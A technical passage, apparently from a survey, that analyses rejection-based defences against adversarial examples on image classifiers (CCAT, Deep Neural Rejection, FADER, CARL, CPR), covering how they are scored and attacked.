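In an extreme case reported by Pang and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack labelled 0.22% of images correctly. When they rejected images according to the probability the network gave the *true* label, accuracy on accepted images rose to 100.0%. Essentially all the accepted images were correct, so they can't have been much more than 0.22% of the total, which means the rule rejected over 99% of images. Pang and colleagues present this as an ideal that no deployed classifier can reach, because the rule requires the correct label. With an ordinary confidence threshold, the same network's accuracy was 98.40% on accepted clean images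 and 0.18% on accepted adversarial ones.

The figure also depends on what the attacker does with images that cannot be turned into accepted errors. In the example of 100 images, 90 remain after excluding the ten that fail when clean. If the attacker forces 35 accepted errors and submits the other 55 images unaltered, accuracy over accepted inputs is 55/90, or 61%. If the attacker also forces the 40 possible rejections, accuracy falls to 15/50, or 30%, even though the number of accepted errors is the same.

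### Fixing the threshold first

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold on clean data before they measure robustness. The order matters because a tester who has already seen the adversarial examples can choose a threshold that rejects those particular examples. If the examples all have confidences between 0.70 and 0.85, a threshold of 0.86 rejects every one, but an attacker who had known the threshold could have aimed for 0.87. Setting the threshold on clean data limits how many clean images the classifier can reject and gives the attack a fixed target.

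The images used to set the threshold should also be separate from those used to measure robustness. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on the last 1,000 test images of each dataset and measured robustness on the first 1,000.

The false rejection rate covers all clean images, so it can exceed a limit set only on *correctly classified* ones. Chen and colleagues allowed a confidence threshold to reject 5% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 validation images. On an adversarially trained network, that threshold rejected 13% of all clean test images. Their accuracy figures imply that the network would have mislabelled about half of the rejected images.

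### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training on MNIST

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a defence by Stutz and colleagues, trains a network to be less confident the further an adversarial example is from the original image. Chen and colleagues tested a CCAT network on MNIST with ε = 0.4, above the 0.3 used in training. The network rejected 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, they found a perturbed version within 0.02 of the original that the network rejected.

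Their total robust losses with the step cost show where the score collapses. In this table, each loss is converted to an accuracy:

| Rejections count as errors within | In brightness levels (out of 255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image only) | 0 | 75.5% |
| 0.004 | about 1 | 74.8% |
| 0.02 | about 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.04 | about 10 | 0.0% |

An adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold scored 0.0% at ε = 0.4 under all four rules. CCAT is therefore either 75.5 points ahead of this network or level with it, depending on the penalty for a rejection.

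Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. When Chen and colleagues used the kind of attack that Stutz and colleagues had designed for CCAT, they measured a robust accuracy with rejection of 85.30%, almost ten percentage points higher than with their own attack.

The 99.30% is a worst-case figure. An attacker can force a rejection with a change of about five brightness levels, but random camera noise of that size may not cause one. The corresponding CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret than the MNIST result. At ε = 8/255, CCAT's robust accuracy with rejection was 27.7%, and it fell to 0.0% once rejections within 0.05ε counted as errors. That distance is 0.4 of a brightness level, and rounding would erase a change that small in a saved picture.

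### Whether rejection should be free

Letting a classifier reject inputs without penalty is easiest to justify when a safe fallback exists and the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine misreads the amount gains nothing if the machine passes the cheque to a clerk. An attacker who only wants to stop the service can also often do so without adversarial examples, for instance by covering a road sign or submitting a blank picture.

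Allowing rejection without penalty, however, ignores the risk of denied service. If a clerk has to read every rejected cheque, an attacker who can force a rejection on almost any image can overwhelm the office with altered cheques that look normal. Designers also have no incentive to make a classifier label slightly altered images correctly rather than reject them, so a defence may reject many inputs that it could have labelled.

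Chen and colleagues let the penalty for rejection fall as the perturbation grows, because a classifier should be able to label a slightly altered image, while a heavily altered one may be impossible to label. Their penalty reflects how hard the image is to classify rather than how much harm the rejection does. A fixed penalty is a better fit when a car fails to read a speed-limit sign, since the harm is the same whether the perturbation measured 0.02 or 0.3.

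The fixed-cost loss can be calculated from the two ends of the error curve. Apart from a small correction for clean images that the classifier rejects, it is R_ε^rej(f) + c·(R_ε(f) − R_ε^rej(f)). For CCAT on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with c = 0.2, this gives 0.245 + 0.2 × 0.755, or about 0.40. The adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold would have a loss close to 1, because the attacker can force an accepted error on nearly every image. At this cost, CCAT would therefore keep most of its lead, even though an attacker can make it reject almost any image.

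## Rejecting inputs that lie far from the training data

The simplest distance-based rejection rule needs no extra training. The classifier stores its training images and rejects any input whose distance from the nearest one exceeds a threshold τ. This can block attacks that use inputs unlike any training image. It is much less effective against small perturbations, because a slightly altered image is almost exactly as far from the training images as the original.

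### The nearest training image

Suppose a clean image x lies at distance m from its nearest training image t, and an attacker moves it to x′, within ε of x. By the triangle inequality,

‖x′ − t‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − t‖ ≤ ε + m.

Suppose a rule rejects any input whose distance from the training data exceeds τ. If a clean image lies at distance m from the training data and an attacker can move it by at most ε, then the rule accepts every image within the attacker's reach when τ ≥ m + ε, including any adversarial examples. For example, if m = 8, τ = 10 and ε = 0.5 under ℓ2, the perturbed image lies at most 8.5 from the training data, so the rule accepts it. The attacker would have to move the image by more than 2, four times ε, before the rule could reject it.

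The distance reaches 8.5 only in the worst case, when the perturbation points directly away from t. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to the line between x and t. A perpendicular perturbation of length 0.5 raises the distance only from 8 to √(8² + 0.5²) ≈ 8.02, and it would need a length of 6 to reach the threshold.

Suppose that m is at most 9.5 for 92% of clean images, between 9.5 and 10 for 3%, and above 10 for 5%. Within ε = 0.5, the rule changes nothing for the 92%, but it may turn some accepted errors into rejections for the 3%. It rejects the remaining 5% even without a perturbation, and rejecting a clean image counts as an error. The rule can therefore raise robust accuracy with rejection by at most 3 percentage points and may lower it by up to 5. A lower threshold would affect more adversarial examples but also reject more clean images.

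Tramèr observes that 8.9 is much larger than the average ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. The nearest digit of any class is at least as close, so the average m must also be well below 8.9, and an image with m = 8 is probably further from the data than most. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so the same typical difference per value gives about twice the distance. If a CIFAR-10 test image differed from its nearest training image by a root mean square of 0.1 per value, m would be 5.5, or eleven times the usual ε of 0.5.

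A classifier can also compare the input with a few prototypes instead of every training image. Prototypes are typical examples that the classifier learns for each class. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that draws a ball around each prototype and treats any point outside all the balls as an outlier. The inequality above still applies, with m as the distance to the nearest prototype and τ as the radius of the balls.

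Small balls can protect a classifier by leaving a gap between the accepted regions of different classes. Suppose two prototypes of different classes lie 12 apart and each ball has a radius of 5.5. The gap between the balls is 1, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can move an input from one ball into the other. However, the classifier also rejects every clean image more than 5.5 from its prototype. Saralajew and colleagues tried the rule but gave no rejection results, so their work doesn't show how often it rejects clean images in real datasets.

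### Confident errors and unfamiliar pictures

Distance from the training data matters more when an attack is unbounded. The two-pixel classifier with training pictures at (0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0) rejects any input more than 0.45 from both. The original image, (0.5, 0.5), is m = 0.30 from the nearest training picture, so the rule accepts every perturbation of length 0.15 or less. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the outputs of the Carlini–Wagner attack at different values of κ. A higher κ makes the attack search for a more confident error.

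| κ | Distance from the original | Distance from the nearest training picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.449 | accepted, barely |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | rejected |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | rejected |

The rule rejects the confident errors but accepts the error closest to the original, which determines robust accuracy at a small ε. It rejects the confident errors only because the attack was not designed to evade it. At (0.48, 0.14), "dark" leads by 1, as in the third row, but the rule accepts this point because it lies 0.44 from the dark training picture. An attacker who knew the rule would have to move 0.36 from the original, instead of 0.30, to cause an equally confident error.

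An attacker may also start from a picture that belongs to none of the classes. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, perturbed pictures from unrelated datasets until a network gave them a chosen label. The attack caused detectors that had caught close to 85% of such pictures to miss up to 99.8% of them. These detectors reject a picture when the network's confidence is below a threshold, and the attack raises that confidence.

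A threshold on pixel distance would hold up better here, because the triangle inequality also works in the other direction. An unrelated picture 14 from the training data is still at least 13.5 away after a perturbation of 0.5, so a rule with τ = 10 keeps rejecting it. (Pictures of unrelated things aren't always far apart in pixels, however, and the rule does nothing about those that start within τ.)

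The distance measure in MagNet, another defence, lacks this property. MagNet trains a network to reconstruct clean images and uses the reconstruction error to estimate how far an input lies from the data. A small change to the input can change the reconstruction by much more, and Sehwag and colleagues evaded MagNet with a success rate close to 100%.

### Distances between learned features

Pixel distance is a crude measure of how alike two pictures are, because moving a handwritten digit slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the digit. Most published rejection rules therefore compare features, the numbers a layer inside the network computes from the picture.

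The triangle inequality still holds between features, but ε no longer limits how far they move. If a layer's features can change by up to L times the change in the input, the condition for accepting the whole ball becomes

τ ≥ m + L·ε,

where m and τ are now distances between features. The factor L can be large, because each layer may stretch what the previous layer passes on. Three layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 4 can together stretch a perturbation by up to 64. With m = 8, τ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the features could then move by up to 32.

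The linear score from the start of the report shows how this happens within a single feature. The perturbation that moved the score by 7 has an ℓ2 length of 0.7, so the feature moved ten times as far as the picture. An attacker chooses the rare directions in which changing the picture moves the features most.

Because the network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features, a feature-based rule can reject perturbations that a pixel-based rule cannot detect. But an attacker can use the same effect to move the features from one class's region into another's, where their distance to the training data is normal again.

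The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the shape of each class's region. For features z, a class mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ estimated from the training images, it is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose a class's features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A displacement of 2 from the class mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 4 in the second, though the Euclidean distance is 2 in both. A detector can reject inputs whose Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is too large.

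Stutz and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector and the nearest-neighbour detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They set each detector's threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images. They counted the images for which an attack found a misclassified version within ε that the detector accepted, and divided by the number of images with at least one accepted version within ε. In a separate test, they started from random noise and perturbed it to raise the network's confidence. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

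| Classifier and rule | SVHN, error within ℓ∞ 0.03 | SVHN, noise accepted | CIFAR-10, error within ℓ∞ 0.03 | CIFAR-10, noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence threshold | 99.9% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 56.0% | 86.3% | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| LID | 91.0% | 8.6% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 73.0% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, both detectors reject nearly all the noise images but give almost no protection against changes within 0.03 (about eight brightness levels). Adversarial training does the opposite. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector lowers the error by about 27 points compared with the ordinary network. This may overstate the gain, since Stutz and colleagues used only two of their seven attacks on the two detectors. The detectors' networks were also larger than the other two.

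A larger perturbation of a real image did not make rejection more likely. When Stutz and colleagues doubled ε to 0.06 on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's error rose slightly to 95.3%. A larger perturbation makes it easier for an attack to reach another class, so these detectors work against inputs that end up far from the training data, regardless of how far the attack moved them.

### Deep Neural Rejection

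*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence that checks the features of earlier layers as well as the last. An earlier version, Neural Rejection, used only the last layer, where even a small perturbation can make an adversarial example indistinguishable from the class it imitates.

Both defences use support vector machines (SVMs) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Such a machine keeps some of its training examples, the support vectors, and scores a class by comparing the features z with each of them:

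s(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b.

The weights wᵢ are positive for examples of the class and negative for the others. With γ = 0.01, an example at a feature distance of 5 from the input contributes 78% of its weight, one at 10 contributes 37%, and one at 20 less than 2%. For an input far from all the examples, the score falls to the constant b, so a threshold above b rejects it.

Deep Neural Rejection trains one SVM on the features of each of three layers. On a ten-class problem, this gives 30 scores, which a fourth SVM combines into ten final scores. If no final score exceeds a threshold θ, the classifier rejects the input. The fourth SVM is trained on scores for images that were not used to train the first three, because their scores on their own training images would be unrealistically good.

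Sotgiu and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each of five runs, they trained the SVMs on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000. The underlying networks had learned from separate sets of 30,000 images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. Sotgiu and colleagues set θ to reject 10% of clean images, a much higher false rejection rate than the 1% that Stutz and colleagues allowed.

Their attack takes the rejection rule into account. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, it minimises

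s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′), with j ranging over the wrong classes but not the rejection class.

This bounded attack lowers the score of the correct class y and raises that of the highest-scoring wrong class, which also helps to lift the wrong class above θ. It looks for the most confident error rather than the nearest one. To avoid getting stuck, it tries a series of step sizes, each double the last, and keeps the best.

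Sotgiu and colleagues plotted their results under attack but did not tabulate the values. Without an attack, the undefended network was slightly more accurate than either defence. Under attack, both defences beat it at every ε, and Deep Neural Rejection slightly beat Neural Rejection. For ε between 0.1 and 1 on CIFAR-10, Neural Rejection rejected more images but still had lower accuracy, so the extra layers in Deep Neural Rejection mainly helped the classifier label the accepted images correctly.

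As ε increased, the rejection rate rose and then fell. A small perturbation moved the features away from every class, and a larger one moved them into the wrong class, where both defences accepted the image. The journal version, *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2020), reports the same pattern.

The scoring overstates the robustness of the two defences because it counts a rejection as an error at ε = 0 but as correct at any larger ε. If a classifier rejects 10% of clean images, changing the images too little to affect any output would raise its measured accuracy by 10 percentage points. Under robust error with rejection, those rejected images would count as errors at every ε.

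The attack was also too weak. Pintor and colleagues, including four of the defence's designers, later reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Its advantage over an undefended network in the original curves is therefore poor evidence that the extra layers make the classifier robust.

### FADER and the cost of comparing

Deep Neural Rejection is slow because it compares each input with thousands of stored examples. Other feature-based rules have the same problem. For instance, Deep k-Nearest Neighbours looks up the training images closest to the input at each of several layers, and rejects the input if these images give too little support to the predicted label.

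*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaces the SVMs with small RBF networks, which use nearly the same formula. It fixes the number of stored examples in advance but learns their positions, so they no longer have to be actual training images. Each example also has its own γ, which determines how quickly its influence fades with distance. Training adjusts the positions, γ values and weights together.

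| Defence and dataset | Stored examples, SVM | Stored examples, FADER | Clean accuracy, SVM | Clean accuracy, FADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Rejection, MNIST | 736 | 10 | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, MNIST | 14,567 | 560 | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| Neural Rejection, CIFAR-10 | 5,257 | 100 | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, CIFAR-10 | 25,555 | 1,000 | 91.3% | 89.2% |

The totals here are sums over the components. Crecchi and colleagues give three of the totals as 11,527, 5,275 and 900, which do not match their own breakdown. The savings range from 26 to 74 times. Crecchi and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, although the last row shows a drop of 2.1 points. They also set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images. If those rejections counted as errors, accuracy on clean images could not exceed 90%, and most of the accuracies here are higher.

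Crecchi and colleagues also showed how an RBF rule can mask gradients. When they attacked Deep Neural Rejection, the search often got stuck in rejected regions where the gradient was close to zero, because the slope of an RBF term falls quickly with distance. With γ = 0.01, the slope of a single term is about a thousand times smaller at a distance of 30 than at 10. They therefore computed gradients on a copy of the defence with a smaller γ. With γ = 0.001, the slope at 30 is more than 300 times larger than with γ = 0.01, so the attack can move back towards the data.

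In a second experiment, the attacker did not know about the defence, and the results resemble the two-pixel example with high κ. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell as ε grew, then rose again, along with the rejection rate, for three of the four detectors near the largest ε of 5. Crecchi and colleagues explain that the adversarial examples had again ended up far from the data. Instead of the Carlini–Wagner attack, they used a bounded attack that maximises confidence, which has an effect similar to that of a high κ. Because the attack was oblivious, the rise shows only that the rules can reject distant errors, not that they can reject the errors an informed attacker would choose.

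### NULL labelling

The rules so far add a distance measure to a network that is already trained. A designer can instead train the network to reject perturbed images, with more confidence as the perturbation grows. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding an output class called NULL for invalid inputs.

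They first trained the network briefly on clean images and attacked it on validation images, changing one pixel at a time until the network misclassified the image. They then used the share of images on which the attack succeeded with fewer than a given number of changed pixels as the target probability of NULL for a perturbation of that size. For example, if changing fewer than 5% of the pixels fools the network on 40% of the images, the target probability of NULL for a perturbation of that size is 0.4.

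The other classes share the remaining probability. With K classes and a parameter q between 0 and 1, the target is

- p for NULL;
- q(1 − p) for the correct class;
- (1 − q)(1 − p)/(K − 1) for each other class.

On MNIST, with K = 10 and q = 0.9, a NULL probability of 0.4 leaves 0.54 for the correct digit and about 0.007 for each of the others. Training then alternates at random between clean images and adversarial examples generated against the current network. The gradual scale matters because new clean images also differ slightly from the training images, and a network that learned to reject every deviation would reject many of them.

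Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Accuracy on clean images barely differed from an ordinary network's (99.46% versus 99.35% on MNIST, and 97.37% versus 97.77% on the traffic signs). The attacker trained a substitute network on a small set of labelled images, used it to make adversarial examples, and tried them on the real network. None worked on MNIST, whereas 78% of targeted examples worked against an ordinary MNIST network at the largest perturbation. On the traffic signs, fewer than 10% of the ℓ∞ examples worked, and almost none of the ℓ0 examples did.

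The traffic-sign classifier usually gave the correct label after a small perturbation and NULL after a large one, and its errors came with perturbations of intermediate size. Hosseini and colleagues used a substitute model to craft every attack, so the experiments don't show what a white-box attacker could do.

### Confidence that falls with distance

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the defence by Stutz and colleagues scored in several ways in an earlier section, trains the network to spread its probability more evenly over all classes as the perturbation grows. An ordinary confidence threshold can then reject the perturbed input, so CCAT needs no extra class.

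Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, an attack looks within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε for the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. Ordinary adversarial training would label the result with the correct class at full confidence. CCAT uses the target

ỹ = λ · onehot(y) + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ,

where onehot(y) gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the others 0, and the second term adds the same amount to every class. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall steeply. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and ten classes, the targets are:

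| Largest pixel change | λ | Correct class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 or more | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A change of 0.02, about five brightness levels, halves λ. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues could make a CCAT network reject almost every MNIST image with a change of that size. The training target has low confidence for changes this large, so the rejections are intended behaviour.

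CCAT measures the distance from a training image only during training. At test time the network receives only the input, and its confidence takes the place of the distance. The network must learn which kinds of change should lower its confidence. Confidence can't simply track the distance to the training images, because a new digit, whose strokes fall in slightly different places, differs from every training digit by much more than 0.3 in some pixels.

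CCAT lowers confidence because a classifier that stayed fully confident in one class beyond the training ball would eventually mislabel images of other classes. Spreading confidence evenly over the classes remains reasonable at any distance from the data. Stutz and colleagues also prove that CCAT has an advantage in a toy problem with two points of different classes exactly ε apart. If the first point makes up 30% of the data, adversarial training has an error of 30% on clean data, because each point's ball contains the other and the training labels conflict. CCAT has no error, because λ is zero at distance ε and the perturbed copies favour neither class.

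The table gives error rates after rejection for networks trained against only ℓ∞ perturbations, scored the same way as the Mahalanobis detector. The training radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. The larger radius was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the other two. "AT" is adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

| Attack | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
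|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, training radius | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, larger radius | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0 | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a narrow border | 73.7% | 0.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

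At the training radius, CCAT is worse than adversarial training on two of the three datasets. It does better against perturbations that neither network was trained on, with the largest advantage on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the advantage nearly disappears at the larger ℓ∞ radius, where both networks fail on more than 90% of images. CCAT also rejected all the attacked noise images on all three datasets and had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. Before rejection, it mislabelled 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for an ordinary network.

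These error rates are lower bounds, and CCAT's are probably looser than the others. Stutz and colleagues combined seven attacks with many restarts and kept the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the best single run against adversarial training gave an error rate of 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%, but the best single run against CCAT gave 23.6%, well below the combined 39.1%. When results depend this much on restarts, a better attack may well reveal more errors. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, an attack by Chen and colleagues gave an error rate of 24.5%, about twice the 11.9% in the table, although they used a slightly different score.

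## Rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary

Rules that measure distance from the training data do little against small perturbations, so a classifier can instead estimate how far an input lies from the decision boundary and reject it if a small change would alter the predicted label. A minimum-norm attack with κ = 0 stops just across the boundary, so this rule rejects whatever the attack returns. The attacker has to push the input further into the wrong class to get an error accepted.

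### How much deeper the attacker has to go

Suppose a picture has a single pixel, and the classifier labels it "light" if its brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The rule rejects every brightness within r = 0.05 of the boundary, from 0.45 to 0.55. If the original is at distance m from the boundary, the attacker now has to move it by m + r to cause an accepted error, but only by m − r to force a rejection.

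| Brightness of the original | Nearest error without the rule | Nearest rejected input | Nearest accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

With ε = 0.1, the rule protects the second picture, because the nearest accepted error is now too far away for an attack to reach. It doesn't help with the first, which the classifier rejects even when clean. The third was already safe, and if rejections count as errors, the rule makes it vulnerable, since a change of 0.07 is now enough to make the classifier reject it.

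An attacker who knows the rule can cross the rejected band by raising κ. On the two-pixel classifier, each unit of κ adds 0.2 to the distance, so any κ above 0.15 gets past a band of 0.03. On a deep network, the attacker would have to find a suitable κ by trial and error.

The extra distance can also be larger than r. The rule accepts an error only if every point within r of it has the same wrong label, so it rejects every error in a pocket too narrow to contain a ball of radius r. If the single-pixel classifier also answered "dark" between 0.70 and 0.74, every point in that strip would lie within 0.02 of an edge, and the rule would reject the whole strip.

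The rule works only if clean images lie well away from the decision boundary. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network, an attack found misclassified images at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.0078, about 2/255, from the originals. A rule with a radius of 4/255, half the usual ε, would reject most clean images there. Designers therefore apply the rule to adversarially trained networks.

### The margin baseline and its price

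Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested this rule as a baseline for a method of their own. They also derived what it costs. Let the signed margin of a clean image be its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the network mislabels it, and let F(d) be the share of images whose signed margin is at most d. For a rule with radius r,

- the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or rejects is F(r);
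- the share for which an attacker can cause an accepted error within ε is at most F(ε − r).

The second limit follows from the triangle inequality. Moving an image by ε changes its signed margin by at most ε. An accepted error has a signed margin below −r, so the original image's signed margin must be below ε − r.

Laidlaw and Feizi found that a normal distribution with mean 0.0298 and standard deviation 0.0406 fitted the margins of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network well at small distances. With ε = 8/255 and r = 4/255, that fit gives 36.4% for both F(r) and F(ε − r), while they measured 37.1% and 29.2%, respectively. Without the rejection rule, the fit gives an error rate of 23.1% on clean inputs and 51.5% under attack, close to the measured 22.9% and 50.9%.

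These figures also give an upper bound on robust error with rejection, which counts both clean errors and accepted errors under attack. Both kinds of error require a small signed margin, so they largely affect the same images, and the robust error is at most F(max(r, ε − r)). According to the fit, a radius of ε/2 would lower the error from 51.5% to 36.4%, but at that radius the classifier rejected 30.1% of clean images.

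*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that if the decision boundary stays fixed, enlarging the rejected region raises clean error and lowers adversarial error, wherever the region lies. The result follows almost directly from the scoring, which counts rejections as errors only on clean inputs. The proof also assumes that the distribution of perturbed inputs stays the same as the region grows. An adaptive attacker would change the perturbations in response, and adversarial error then might not fall, though it still couldn't rise.

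The placement of the band around the boundary matters. Al Makdah and colleagues show that, with one-dimensional inputs, slightly widening any edge of the best band for a given clean error must remove the same amount of adversarial error per unit of clean error added. The best band may therefore be wider on one side if one class is more spread out than the other, whereas a rule with a single radius makes both sides equal.

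### Learning where to reject

Laidlaw and Feizi's own method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains a network with an extra output for rejection. The network learns the labels and the rejected region together, so it needs no fixed radius and no search at test time. For a clean image x and a perturbed version x′, the main part of its training loss is

−log p_y(x) + λ · ℓ(x′),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. They tried two forms of ℓ:

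- sum: −log(p_y + p_⊥);
- product: (−log p_y) · (−log p_⊥).

Here p_⊥ is the probability of rejection. Both forms of the loss are small if the probability of either the correct class or rejection is close to 1. For example, if a perturbed image gets a probability of 0.1 for the correct class and 0.8 for rejection, the sum form gives a loss of 0.11 and the product form 0.51, while ordinary cross-entropy gives 2.30. A larger λ leads to more rejections. Unlike NULL labelling, CARL sets no target probability for rejection, so the network can learn either to label an input or to reject it.

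When Laidlaw and Feizi chose each training example x′ to maximise ℓ directly, training tended to produce masked gradients and often failed to converge. They switched to losses based on logits, but a network trained against one of these was usually weak against another, so they picked a loss at random each time. Some attacks also jumped over narrow gaps between the correct region and the rejected one. They fixed this by shrinking the steps during the attack.

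The table pairs margin rules with CARL networks of similar robustness on CIFAR-10. All the CARL networks here use the product loss.

| Classifier | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, mislabelled | Accepted error within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule, r = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| Margin rule, r = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
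| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Margin rule, r = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL beats the baseline, but the differences here are small, at most about three percentage points in either correct labels or accepted errors. However, they tested CARL more harshly, scoring it by the union of six attacks and the margin rule by a single attack with 100 steps. For CARL with λ = 1/2, the best single attack caused errors on 22.3% of images, compared with 28.2% for the union of all six, so the margin rule's error rates are probably too low.

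CARL's clearest advantage is that it seldom mislabels a clean image. Both methods also reject most pure noise, although neither measures distance from the training data. The margin rule with r = 4/255 rejected 94.0% of noise images, and the three CARL networks rejected at least 99.9%. No attacker had altered this noise, so the test was easier than the one Stutz and colleagues used.

### Consistent prediction-based rejection

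Chen and colleagues developed the margin rule into a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step version of the fast gradient sign method, to look for a different label nearby. For each input x, CPR does the following:

1. The network labels x.
2. Starting from x, PGD takes a fixed number of steps that raise the cross-entropy loss on that label, without going further than r from x under ℓ∞.
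3. The network labels the point where the search ended. If the label has changed, CPR rejects x, and otherwise it returns the label from the first step.

The search has no random start, so CPR always gives the same answer for the same input.

On MNIST, the radius is 0.1 and PGD takes 20 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the radius is 0.0055, about 1.4 brightness levels, and PGD takes ten steps of 0.001. Chen and colleagues chose the radius so that CPR rejects about 1% of correctly classified validation images on MNIST and about 5% on the other two datasets. On the full clean CIFAR-10 test set, which includes images the network mislabels, CPR rejected 9.57% of images. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the network would have mislabelled more than half of the rejected images.

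If only clean rejections count as errors, the margin analysis favours a radius of ε/2, or 0.0157 on CIFAR-10. CPR uses about a third of that because the limit on false rejections determines the radius in practice. As a result, CPR gives much less protection than the rule could in theory.

### The theorem behind CPR

Chen and colleagues' first theorem covers every point on their scoring curve, on which rejections count as errors within αε of the original. Let f* be a classifier that never rejects, and let f be the same classifier with a rule that rejects everything within r of the boundary. Then

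R_ε^rej(f, α) ≤ R_ε′(f*), where ε′ is the larger of αε + r and ε − r.

In words, the classifier with the rule is at least as robust as the original classifier would be against an attacker limited to ε′. The proof considers the two ways in which f can fail:

- *An accepted error at x″, within ε of x.* The rule accepted x″, so every point within r of it has the same wrong label. Moving back towards x by r gives a point that f* also mislabels, at a distance of at most ε − r.
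- *A rejection at x′, within αε of x.* A boundary lies within r of x′, so f* makes an error at a distance of at most αε + r from x.

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, though neither step depends on the number of classes. With ε = 8/255 and r = 2/255, it gives these limits:

| Rejections count as errors within | ε′ |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean image only) | 6/255 |
| 4/255 | 6/255 |
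| 6/255 | 8/255 |
| 8/255 | 10/255 |

In the first two rows, the attacker effectively loses a quarter of the allowed perturbation. In the last row, the attacker gains a quarter, because the rejected band is easier to reach than the boundary. A larger radius increases both effects. At α = 0 and r = ε/2, ε′ is half of ε, which is the factor of two in Tramèr's theory of rejection.

The gain in accuracy depends on how many clean images lie at a distance between ε′ and ε from the boundary, and is small if few do. If every image is at least 6/255 away and f* labels them all correctly, then f correctly labels every perturbed image within 4/255 and makes no accepted errors within 8/255.

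### Results on three datasets

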